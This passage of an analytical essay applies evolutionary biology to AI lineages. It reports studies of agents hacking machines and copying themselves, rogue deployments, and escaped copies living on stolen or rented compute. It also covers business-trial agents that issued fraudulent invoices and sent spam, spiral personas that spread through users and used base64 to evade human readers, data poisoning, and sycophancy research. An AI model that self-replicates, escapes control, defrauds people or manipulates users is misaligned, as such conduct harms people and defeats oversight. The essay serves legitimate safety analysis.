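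By May, models had completed the whole sequence in a test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an agent broke into a machine and set up a working copy of itself there. The copy did the same to another machine, and the chain continued for three steps. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the success rate in this test rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year.

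Import AI (2026) describes another test, in which an agent found a weakness about 80 percent of the time, exploited it in 53 percent of those cases, and copied itself in 88 percent of the cases where the exploit worked, for an overall success rate of about 37 percent. A copy that tried three such targets would produce 1.1 new copies on average, and a lineage, like an infection, can spread when that number is above 1. But the test supplied tools that helped with the copying, and in the real world people would be trying to stop the agent.

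Size is another obstacle. Security experts told Live Science that the weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes, so moving them across a monitored network would probably attract attention. Small models are easier to move but less capable. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices, such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they combined them. Larger models, starting with the open-weight GLM-5.2, could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. The first AI lineage to spread by itself may therefore come from a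 small open model, and have that model's habits, rather than from the assistants most people use.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale. They based this on two studies with conflicting results, both of systems from mid-2025 or earlier. The later demonstrations have made the rating out of date for ability in tests. Uuk and colleagues also warned that artificial tests may be a poor guide to what happens outside them, and that concern still applies. They added that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities both realistically and responsibly.

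There is less evidence that models tend to copy themselves unasked. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by models released up to October 2025, although Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which models copied themselves without authorisation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger models in a family generally posed a higher risk of replicating, and that models that reasoned explicitly before acting tended to be more restrained.

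METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected this to change within months. The companies could have withdrawn from the exercise without outsiders knowing, so a company with worse results might have had a reason to leave.

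*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that someone could deliberately release a highly autonomous agent. Although the agent would not have exfiltrated itself, it would face the same problem of finding computers to run on.

### Living on other people's computers

A copy that runs on strangers' devices resembles a symbiont that spreads horizontally. If the owners are its hosts, it moves between people who may have no connection to one another, and it can leave a device before the owner's success or failure affects it. It uses the owner's electricity and processing power and gives nothing in return, so it is a parasite, though perhaps a mild one.

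Zhou and Freeman expect such a lineage to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days when left alone, it would grow by 26 percent a day, and people would have to remove about 21 percent of the copies each day to keep the number steady. Because there would be no central machine to switch off, the lineage's survival would depend mainly on how fast people found and removed the copies.

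This might still favour copies that do little harm. A copy that used all of a TV box's processing power might reach a new device every two days, but the picture would stutter and the owner would unplug the box after four days, so the copy would leave two new ones. A copy that used a tenth of the power might take five days to reach each new device but go unnoticed for 30, and leave six. This is the transmission–virulence trade-off again. It favours copies that the owner doesn't notice, but it doesn't favour improving the picture. The trade-off can also only shape copies that differ in how much power they use and pass that difference on, which exact copies would not do.

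Some agents could spread without carrying any weights. *Personality self-replicators* considers agents such as OpenClaw, whose character is stored in a few text files and which use a language model to do their thinking. These files are far easier to copy than weights, but the copy relies more on outside resources, including a model it can use. Such an agent is like a virus, which carries a few genes and uses a cell's machinery, whereas an AI that copies its own weights is more like a bacterium, which has its own machinery. If a company runs the model, it can cut off the agent's access.

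"Free-living" describes an organism that does not live in or on a host. *Vibrio fischeri* can survive in the sea, for example, while *Buchnera* can't live outside an aphid. An AI copy that rented a server would be free-living only in a loose sense, because the server would still belong to someone. But the copy could switch to another owner's server, much as an animal can move to a new feeding ground. A copy that paid its own bills would still depend on people, just as free-living organisms depend on other species, often for food.

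### Cancers that spread between animals

Most cancers die with the animal they started in, but a few have become lineages that spread to other animals. Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* mentions a venereal tumour of dogs, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils and several cancers of bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. In each case, cells evaded the controls that normally limit growth in the body, and their descendants spread from animal to animal and kept mutating and evolving over many generations. Like influenza, these cancers are vertical in the descent sense, since each cell comes from an earlier one, and horizontal in the symbiosis sense.

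Rainey takes the cancers to show that something produced within a lineage can become a separate evolving population that harms the animals it came from. AI similarly comes from humans, and in one of Rainey's three routes, AI lineages reproduce and evolve on their own.

The comparison works best if the developer is the host. A rogue deployment that stays on the developer's machines is like an ordinary tumour, which grows in one body and dies with it. Self-exfiltration is like the tumour spreading to a second animal, after which the lineage no longer needs its original host and may outlive it. The comparison fails if the host is all of humanity, because there is no second host to spread to.

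Even if the developer counts as the host, an escaped model differs from a transmissible cancer in what it needs from a new host. A dog's tumour can live in another dog because the two bodies are alike. An escaped model needs a suitable computer, and it matters little whether that computer belongs to an AI company, a bank or a family. A cancer also always needs an animal host, whereas an AI might eventually be able to run without any particular human host.

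The more important difference is how the harmful traits arise. Cancer cells vary as they divide, and those that evade the body's controls leave more descendants. A model would get its ability to escape from training for other purposes, such as writing code, and its exact copies would not vary. It could therefore escape with its honest and careful habits intact. But models inclined to leave would be more likely to escape. If one model in a thousand tended to leave whenever it could, most escaped copies would come from that model and share its other dispositions.

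Rainey also doesn't think that a lineage of this kind must stay hostile. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited their group could, under the right conditions, become the founders of new groups. But those conditions tied the cells' future to the group's reproduction. An escaped AI would need something similar, such as Rainey's rule that children inherit their parents' AI, and escaping would make it less likely that any such rule applied to it.

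### Agents that try to pay their own way

People have already given AI agents money and told them to earn more. None of the agents described here had escaped. People set them up to test whether an AI could run a business, which an escaped copy would have to do to support itself through honest work.

In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand a working iPhone app. It began with $350 and 61 users and ended with $250.50, 66 users and no new revenue. It made several good changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447.

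Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the experiment for 72 hours with seven leading models, giving each a computer and $300. Again, none earned anything. Nearly all chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Together they spent about $360 on purchases and other transactions and ran up about $2,800 in model usage fees, or about $133 per agent per day. If the agents had needed to pay those fees out of their $300, the money would have lasted a little over two days on average.

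Some of the agents used less honest methods. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, but if the strangers had paid, the money would have covered an average agent's fees about thirty times over.

Running Unattended is a slower attempt, in which an AI has 60 days to turn $100 into $10,000 of revenue without spamming or pretending to be human. The AI sells a $39 guide to running a business the way it does. A person had to set up the accounts, because an AI can't legally open a bank account. By the end of the second day it had 24 visitors and no sales. According to its log, another AI-run business still had no revenue after about 200 days.

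These trials are few and mostly very short, and many human businesses also earn nothing in their first three days. The wider market for agents' services also looks small. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 96,056 services with measured use in the 30 days to December 2, 2026. At list prices, their work was worth $74,931, or 78 cents per service. Some services earned more than this average, and people may run many of them, so the figure is weak evidence of what the most capable agent could earn.

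An agent that paid all its own bills might still depend on its developer. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials relied on paid access to models, and a company that sells access can withdraw it. An agent would need both an income and a model it could run elsewhere to be free of the developer. That model could be an open-weight one, so the agent would not need to have exfiltrated anything.

### Whether escape weakens coupling

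Whether an escaped copy has the weakest coupling of all depends on how it gets its computing power, even though it has left the people who made it and might not serve anyone.

| Where the copy gets its computing | Whose success it depends on | Closest biological comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its developer's machines, without permission | The developer's, whether or not users do well | A tumour confined to one body |
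| Strangers' devices, without permission | The owners', but only enough to keep the devices running | A parasite that spreads horizontally |
| Rented machines, paid for by useful work | Its customers' | A cleaner fish, which feeds on other fishes' parasites |
| Rented machines, paid for by fraud | Its victims', but only enough for them to have money to take | A mosquito |
| Machines that it builds and powers itself | No one's | A plant |

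An escaped copy might do the accounts for 50 shops that each pay it $10 a day. If its computers cost $400 a day, it has $100 a day left over. If 15 of the shops close, its income falls to $350 and it can no longer pay for its computers. If it does the accounts so well that the shops' recommendations bring in 10 more customers, its surplus doubles and it can soon afford a second copy. These customers influence the copy's survival more directly than users influence an ordinary assistant's survival, because no developer decides which of the copy's habits the next version will keep.

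That influence has the usual limits of partner choice. The shops might not know they are dealing with an escaped AI, and if it cheated them, they would have no company to sue. The copy could also replace customers it had ruined, as long as new ones kept coming. And it would depend on customers only while useful work paid better than the alternatives. Qwen, for example, turned to false invoices within three days, after email providers blocked its messages.

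A copy on stolen computers fits the claim much better. Live Science mentions an agent linked to Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency without permission, using resources that others were paying for. An escaped copy could sustain itself the same way, even if nobody found it useful. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can favour a helpful lineage by restoring it first after a failure, but a lineage that restores itself depends less on people doing this.

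Even this copy would depend on people to make devices, connect them and keep the power on, so it would stop if human industry collapsed. But depending on people gives it little reason to help them, because any rival lineage would benefit just as much from a working electricity grid. To escape this dependence, an AI would have to make and power its own computers, which would require mines, chip factories and power stations as well as software. People would then matter to it mainly as competitors for land, materials and energy, or as a possible threat.

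## Dispositions that spread through text and users

Anyone can paste a paragraph describing an AI character into a chatbot, and the model may then adopt the character's manner, opinions and apparent aims. If the conversation persuades the user to post the paragraph online, the character can reach strangers without anyone copying the model's weights.

### The spiral personas of 2025

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes something like this happening on Reddit. In the spring of 2025, many ChatGPT users began to report that their AI had "awakened". Lopez calls these AI characters spiral personas, because so many of them wrote obsessively about "the Spiral", a symbol of self-awareness, growth and unity among AIs. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Most began with GPT-4o, but OpenAI had released that model almost a year earlier,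 so Lopez mainly suspects an update on March 27. Users said that an April 10 update, which let ChatGPT remember past chats, contributed.

A user would typically post an introduction on the persona's behalf, then a long manifesto in which the AI described its own consciousness. Posts about the AI would then crowd out the user's earlier interests, and the AI would write more and more of them. Some users pasted their chatbot's replies under posts written by other people's chatbots, so that two personas conversed through their users. In one exchange the personas switched to base64, a standard code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Lopez presumes that the users no longer knew what they were pasting.

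CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), also by Lopez, reports that about 30 percent of cases led to a project. Some users posted "seeds", short prompts designed to bring out a spiral persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", collections of information that define a particular persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another model. Users also founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, many with the stated purpose of getting into the training data of future models.

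Users moved personas from GPT-4o to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, often at the AI's suggestion. One commenter on Lopez's post condensed a persona into a short text and got the same character from several companies' models. But models that reason before answering returned to their usual manner. Lopez tried a few seed prompts on the newer GPT-5 and got this kind of persona about half the time.

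The effects on users that Lopez mentions range from preventing a suicide to causing one. She judged most of the relationships harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs, but she thought most cases did not involve psychosis. She based these judgements mostly on what people had posted, without interviewing or diagnosing them.

### Counting the cases

Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and had recorded 115 cases by hand when she published her findings in September 2025. She guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands.

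A commenter pointed out that any such estimate depends on how much a persona changes its user's posting habits. Most people write little or nothing online. If people with spiral personas post just as rarely, more than a million might be affected. If the personas lead most of their users to promote them online, a few thousand is more likely. Lopez replied that perhaps 30 percent of the accounts were new, which fits the second possibility, although their owners may have had older accounts.

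Loupia (2026), in *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA*, reports that Lopez recorded about 10,000 cases in 2025. That is 87 times Lopez's September tally but within the range she had guessed, so the figure is probably an estimate rather than a count.

### What the parasite would be

Lopez used "parasitic" mainly as a description. *Persona parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites predicts, starting with what is replicating. It treats the persona as a symptom and the parasite as a pattern of information that can live in both models and people. On this account, the pattern resembles a virus more than a bacterium because it can't move or act by itself.

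Models and people are therefore both hosts, and a kind persona can be part of a harmful pattern. The post's author adds in the comments that screening could make such patterns harder to recognise. If developers remove every persona that seems deceptive or hostile, those that remain will be sincere and friendly, including any that harm their users as they spread. Expressions of suffering might spread in the same way. A persona that writes movingly about its fear of deletion gives its user a reason to post on its behalf, whether or not it feels anything.

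A commenter on Lopez's post objected that this approach leaves out what people believe. Describing Christianity as an unusual kind of text that infects human hosts, for example, would miss that Christians spread it because they think it is true. Users who believe that their AI is conscious and in danger may likewise be acting out of misguided kindness. Another commenter replied that claims of consciousness can help a persona spread even if they are false. That is true, but it only partly answers the objection, because these patterns spread only when people choose to copy them. Predicting which will succeed therefore requires some idea of what persuades people.

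### Four routes and their expected harm

The post then applies the transmission–virulence trade-off. A pattern that depends on its user continuing to talk for months should do less harm than one that depends only on the user uploading a file. The table lists the post's four routes and classifies each in the symbiosis sense, with people as the hosts.

| Route | What the pattern needs from its user | Harm the post expects | Transmission between people |
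| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One user keeps up a long relationship with a persona | Weeks or months of continued use | Low, perhaps even a benefit | None, because the pattern persists in the same host |
| A user posts seeds for strangers | Enough health to post and to be convincing | Higher | Horizontal |
| A user publishes text that later models learn from | One upload | Potentially the highest | Horizontal, if it reaches those models' users |
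| Models exchange messages with one another | Nothing | Unclear, since harming people carries no penalty | Horizontal, if it reaches new users |

On the second route, harming a person might even help the pattern spread. A visibly unwell person is bad at persuading others, but according to the post, a dramatic breakdown also attracts attention.

The post compares the first route to parasites that spread through close contact. However, a conversation that continues for months with the same person reaches no new human host, and neither does a persona that a user carries from GPT-4o to a later model. Both are cases of persistence, which would become vertical transmission only if the user's children got the persona from the user.

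Mild personas can become common without any inheritance, because they last longer. Suppose 100 mild and 100 harmful personas arise every week, and the mild ones last 50 weeks while the harmful ones last 5. After a year, about 5,000 mild personas and 500 harmful ones will be in use, even if none has ever produced another. New personas will still be half mild and half harmful.

If we count models as the hosts, moving a persona from GPT-4o to Claude is horizontal transmission, because neither model descends from the other. Moving it to GPT-4o's successor looks more like vertical transmission, but the user copies the persona over as text and could just as easily give it to a rival company's model.

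The text files that define agents such as OpenClaw work in much the same way. If an agent's owner switches to a new model and keeps the files, the agent's character carries over to the new model and stays with the same person. If the owner publishes the files and strangers install them, the transmission is horizontal.

### How much a seed carries

These patterns can evolve only if seeds or spores pass on the differences between them. One commenter on Lopez's post suggested that seeds and spores might only trigger something already present in the model, and compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion transmits little information because the other protein already had the potential to misfold.

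Some evidence supports this view. CivAI reports that spiral personas usually seemed to appear spontaneously, without a seed. Some users were upset to find other people posting what they thought were their own insights, and suspected theft. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* adds that Lopez induced similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 3 4B. That model's training data ended in August 2024, before the spiral personas became common, so it could not have learned the behaviour from their manifestos.

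If the model supplies most of the persona, changing a seed's wording will make little difference to the persona, and selection will have little variation to act on. Researchers could test this by giving the same model two different spores, having each persona write a new spore, and repeating this for several rounds. If the two characters stayed distinct, the text would be transmitting them. If both turned into the same spiral mystic, the model would be supplying most of the character.

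Seeds may also have spread too poorly to sustain the episode. Suppose 30 percent of personas lead to a project, every project distributes a seed, and the seed works half the time. For each persona to produce one new persona on average, about seven people would have to try each project's seed (0.3 × 7 × 0.5 ≈ 1). The true number would be higher because many projects didn't distribute seeds, although seeds may have worked more often on GPT-4o. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a report by The Verge that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement.

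### The predictions so far

*persona parasitology* makes four predictions:

1. Distinct strains should appear within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships while others burned out quickly, and some would suit Reddit while others suited Discord or people with no interest in mysticism.
2. Features that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and campaigning for AI rights, should become more widespread. Decorative features such as spirals and alchemical symbols should change or disappear.
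3. If companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear, perhaps within months.
4. Harm should become more polarised, with many quiet, mild cases, some dramatic ones and fewer in between. The post is particularly unsure about this.

The first prediction can be tested. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. Parasitology would be a less useful guide if individual personas commonly used several transmission routes at once.

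As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published data that would settle any of the four. The available evidence gives little support to the first two. Brinsa's account from September 2026 describes the same mixture of the Spiral, consciousness, AI rights and a duty to spread the word. But such accounts draw heavily on Lopez's cases from 2025, and someone looking for spirals would miss a strain that had dropped them. The post suggests get-rich-quick schemes as one possible new niche, and observers might mistake a persona in that niche for an ordinary scam.

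Lopez's cases also show personas using several routes together. One message in the base64 conversation contained a plan for three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week, along with assignments for recruits to test seeds on different systems. This was in 2025, before strains had much time to separate. According to the post, if the phenomenon stayed small, there might be too few generations for strains to appear by late 2026, in which case parasitology would still not have been much use for forecasting.

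The third prediction is hard to check. In 2025, Lopez had already found coded messages and discussions of how to evade human readers, so finding more now would not show that the personas had adapted to new filters.

### A trait of one model

A commenter on *persona parasitology* offers a simpler explanation: GPT-4o learned that vaguely spiritual nonsense pleased some users and began steering suitable conversations towards it. On this account, the seeds and secret codes are mostly decoration that makes the conversations more exciting. Because the explanation relies only on ordinary training, it avoids the objection that such patterns do not evolve by natural selection. Training had a similar effect when OpenAI's reward for playfulness led ChatGPT to keep mentioning goblins.

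The commenter's main evidence is that new cases stopped appearing in large numbers after GPT-4o's retirement. According to CivAI, about half the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025. A moderator of r/ControlProblem, a Reddit forum that used to receive many such posts, had the impression they had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. Loupia, by contrast, reported in August 2026 that spiralism was still gaining followers.

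The decline fits the one-model explanation, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, so many people still had access to the model while accounts were going quiet. People also lose interest in new hobbies, and Lopez did not compare these accounts with accounts devoted to another hobby. In September 2025, she had the impression that the number of cases was still growing, but more slowly.

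About half the tracked accounts kept posting, and users had already moved some personas to other companies' models. It seems most likely that GPT-4o started most cases and that text and loyal users could then keep a persona going elsewhere. Gemma's behaviour suggests that other models can produce something similar when prompted, but GPT-4o seems to have been unusual in doing so unprompted.

Other models could also end a persona. CivAI quotes a user who believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged ChatGPT's claims. ChatGPT then told the user it had only been trying to please them. Lopez suspects this confession was also flattery.

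Loyal users may have helped preserve GPT-4o as well. During the campaign to bring it back, an OpenAI employee said that many of the messages he received asking for its return were "clearly written by 4o". Text that passes through users can therefore influence which weights a company keeps in service.

### Text that later models learn from

Text can also pass a disposition to a model that does not yet exist. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. A widely copied manifesto could add a character or make an existing one more prominent.

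A disposition might not need much text to spread through training data. *persona parasitology* cites research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data, in which the amount needed did not grow with the size of the dataset. But developers can filter what they collect, and Lopez recommends that they leave out spiral writings. Marks and colleagues suggest adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training data.

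A manifesto's chance of entering a training dataset hardly depends on whether the persona helped or harmed the person who posted it. Web crawlers can copy the text in either case, and the developer then decides whether to keep it.

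## Which routes tie an AI's persistence to human success

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours, much as ours depends on the lower animals. Lo and Zhao take this conjecture as their starting point. Butler's comparison is not entirely comforting, since people eat many of the animals they depend on, but there is a reasonable argument behind it:

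1. An AI lineage needs humans in order to persist.
2. Humans support the lineages that help them.
3. Copies and successors inherit helpful dispositions.
4. Helpful lineages therefore last longer than unhelpful ones.

AI lineages need humans today, since even a copy on stolen computers relies on human industry. But the argument works only if a lineage needs something that people can give to helpful lineages and withhold from others.

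Copies and successors can inherit helpful dispositions, though they inherit useless ones too, such as ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

The argument therefore depends mostly on whether humans really do support the lineages that help them, and how accurately they do it.

### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao model AI lineages that compete for resources. Their basic unit, the instance, is enough computing power to run one copy of a reference model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either helps people, which uses up a fraction c of its earnings, or spends all its earnings on making more instances. A lineage's aligned share, f, is the proportion of its instances that help, and the lineage passes this trait on.

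In each generation, a shock hits the whole lineage with probability p. The instances share weights, data centres and power supplies, so one serious failure can stop them all at once. Humans then restore each helpful instance with probability s, the targeting accuracy, and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Each restored instance leaves hH offspring. The lineage can also recover without people, which adds hA offspring for every instance, helpful or not.

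| Average offspring | After a shock (probability p) | In a normal generation (probability 1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful instance | s × hH + hA | m × (1 − c) |
| Unhelpful instance | (1 − s) × hH + hA | m |

Here m is the number of new instances an unhelpful instance can pay for in a normal generation. After a shock, a helpful instance leaves r × hH more offspring than an unhelpful one, where r = 2s − 1. If people restore instances at random, s is 0.5 and r is 0. If they never make a mistake, s and r are both 1.

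Growth compounds over the generations, so one disaster can cancel many good years. The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

growth = p × ln[(1 − s)hH + hA + f × r × hH] + (1 − p) × ln[m(1 − f × c)]

Suppose targeting is perfect and lineages cannot restore themselves. A lineage with no helpful instances grows fastest until the first shock, which destroys it. A lineage in which every instance helps survives shocks well but loses a fraction c of its growth in every normal generation. A mixture does better than either. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives the best mixture:

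f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises with the risk of a shock and falls with the cost of helping. The next term is subtracted because humans sometimes restore unhelpful instances by mistake. The last term is subtracted to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

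Suppose the chance of a shock in each generation is 2 percent (p = 0.02) and helping costs 5 percent of earnings (c = 0.05). Then p/c is 0.40. At a targeting accuracy of 0.9, r is 0.8 and human mistakes subtract 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12.

| Targeting accuracy, s | Self-restoration relative to human restoration, hA/hH | Aligned share, f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 |
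| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

In the first row, a lineage with an aligned share of 0.40 grows about 1.2 percent faster per generation than one in which every instance helps. The other rows show that the incentive to help is fragile. With these values of p and c, selection favours no helping at all if targeting accuracy is below about 0.78, even when lineages cannot restore themselves. If their capacity to restore themselves reaches about 41 percent of the human capacity to restore them, selection favours no helping even with perfect targeting.

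People can also reward helpful instances in normal times, for example with money or data. Let B be this reward as a fraction of an instance's normal yield. Selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps whenever r × B is at least c. At a targeting accuracy of 0.9, a reward of 6.25 percent covers the 5 percent cost, but at 0.6 the reward would have to be 25 percent. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours cooperation when relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Targeting accuracy plays the role that relatedness plays among symbionts. For commercial AI, regular payments probably matter more than rescue after a disaster, because customers pay every month.

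### Why dependence on humanity is not enough

If people restore and reward instances at random, helpful and unhelpful ones get the same support, but helping puts the helpful ones at a disadvantage. Selection then drives the share of helpful instances towards zero. This is true even if no AI could survive without people.

A more prosperous humanity doesn't solve the problem, because every lineage shares the benefit, just as when all of humanity is a single host. In the formula, hH matters only relative to hA, so when lineages cannot restore themselves, doubling human capacity doesn't change the favoured share. When they can, a larger hH strengthens the incentive to help, but for every lineage.

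Dependence provides some protection. Lo and Zhao prove that AI cannot drive the human population to zero if AI lineages cannot restore themselves and humans' ability to restore them weakens as the human population shrinks. As people become fewer, each shock cuts the AI population more deeply, which gives people a chance to recover. In one simulation, humans declined, the AI population collapsed, and then both grew again. People would survive under these conditions, but their AI might still be doing them more harm than good.

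Even if the aligned share is positive, the overall effect of AI on human population growth may be negative. If an unhelpful instance does half as much harm as a helpful one does good, at least a third of instances must help to avoid this. The share of 0.40 in the worked example is large enough, but the share of 0.28 is not, although the only difference is that people make a mistake one time in ten.

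### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage can spend resources on its own backups instead of on helping people. With a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and a cost of 0.05, each unit of earnings spent on helping adds r × hH/c, or 16 × hH, to restoration after a shock. If a unit spent on backups adds more than that, selection favours backups and no helping at all. The change is abrupt because moving any spending from helping to backups then increases restoration.

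Growth in the AI population can have a similar effect without new technology. If human capacity is limited and the number of instances doubles, each gets half as much restoration, so hA/hH doubles. In the worked example, raising hA/hH from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the favoured share from about 0.16 to 0.03.

People may also stop targeting their rewards, because checking whether an AI helped takes time and effort, while everyone benefits from the better AI that results. Lo and Zhao model a population in which some people target carefully and the rest reward at random. In their worked example, assuming careful people are always right, selection favours helping only if they make up more than 55 percent of the population. When everyone benefits equally, careful people spend time and effort that others don't, and the model predicts that they will disappear.

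That prediction relies on differences in human reproduction, which would take generations to have an effect. People could stop checking much sooner because it is tedious. They could also pay specialists to check for everyone, as they do with food and medicines.

Punishing unhelpfulness can fail if the penalty is too weak or too strong. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge one instance in ten. Genuine helpfulness wins only if the penalty for seeming unhelpful is between about 12 and 56 percent of growth. With a weaker penalty, instances grow faster by being unhelpful and taking the punishment. With a stronger one, mistaken penalties slow the genuinely helpful instances so much that the pretenders overtake them. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of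 Human-AI Coexistence* uses a different model, but its simulations also suggest that both too little and too much governance can spoil the partnership.

### What the model leaves out

The best mixture is possible only if instances of the same lineage act independently, so that some help while others do not. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in each generation. Mixing then has no value, and the favoured share of helping instances is either 0 or 1. In the worked example with a targeting accuracy of 0.9 and no self-restoration, this share drops from 0.28 to 0. Accuracy would have to reach about 0.93 for helping to be favoured.

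Selection may also be too slow to matter. A shock with a 2 percent chance per generation comes once in 50 generations on average, or once every 12 to 50 years. Until then, a lineage with an aligned share of 0.40 shrinks by 2 percent per generation relative to a wholly unhelpful rival, so after 50 generations without a shock, its relative size would be 36 percent of what it was at the start. In three simulated cases, the median time for a population to get close to its favoured share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. Developers will probably change their training methods many times before then.

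Nobody has good estimates of the model's parameters. Lo and Zhao therefore drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming no rewards in normal times and no self-restoration. The favoured share exceeded what human survival required in only 2.4 percent of them. A reward of 20 percent in normal times raised this to 36.4 percent. These figures depend on the chosen ranges and are not probabilities of survival.

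The model also assumes that s is at least one half, so at worst people reward AI at random, but they could prefer the less helpful AI. It also treats humans as one population that both receives the help and gives the rewards, whereas in practice one person may choose an AI that affects another.

### What users reward

Users can act as partner choosers by keeping an assistant they like and leaving one they don't. But they may not know whether an answer was good advice, even though they can easily tell whether it was pleasant.

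*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a partner-choice experiment. In it, 500 people discussed a personal matter with three unlabelled AIs: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever the user thought, one that stayed neutral, and one that challenged the user. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the one third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

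In a separate three-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned AIs to 1,364 people. Participants with the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they did not spend less time with other people. The harm was small, but the users gained little beyond pleasant conversations.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were about 25 percent more convinced they were right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier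 version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that users rated the quality of the sycophantic AI's answers about 9 percent higher.

Real usage shows a similar pattern, with an important exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over personal decisions and moral judgements. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

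The exception was conversations in which users had acted on the AI's words and often regretted it, for instance after sending a former partner a message it had written. Approval of these was well below average. But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Users seem to give harmful conversations lower approval only when they notice the harm.

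These ratings don't feed directly into the next model. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit answers that take over the user's judgement. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither increased nor reduced the problem much, whereas user ratings rewarded such answers.

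The best evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic in that it raised arguments more often when they supported the user's view. Yet on average the conversations moved people away from their initial leanings, and made their answers more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings.

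When Conlon and Schwardmann made a second chatbot even more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy.

The two sets of results are compatible if people want some flattery but not too much. They also concern different kinds of decision. Someone dividing an investment between two funds wants relevant facts and may find praise distracting, while someone describing a quarrel with a sister may want sympathy and has no correct answer to compare with the AI's. Partner choice probably favours helpful assistants more strongly for tasks like the investment than for tasks like the quarrel.

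### Liking an assistant and wanting it

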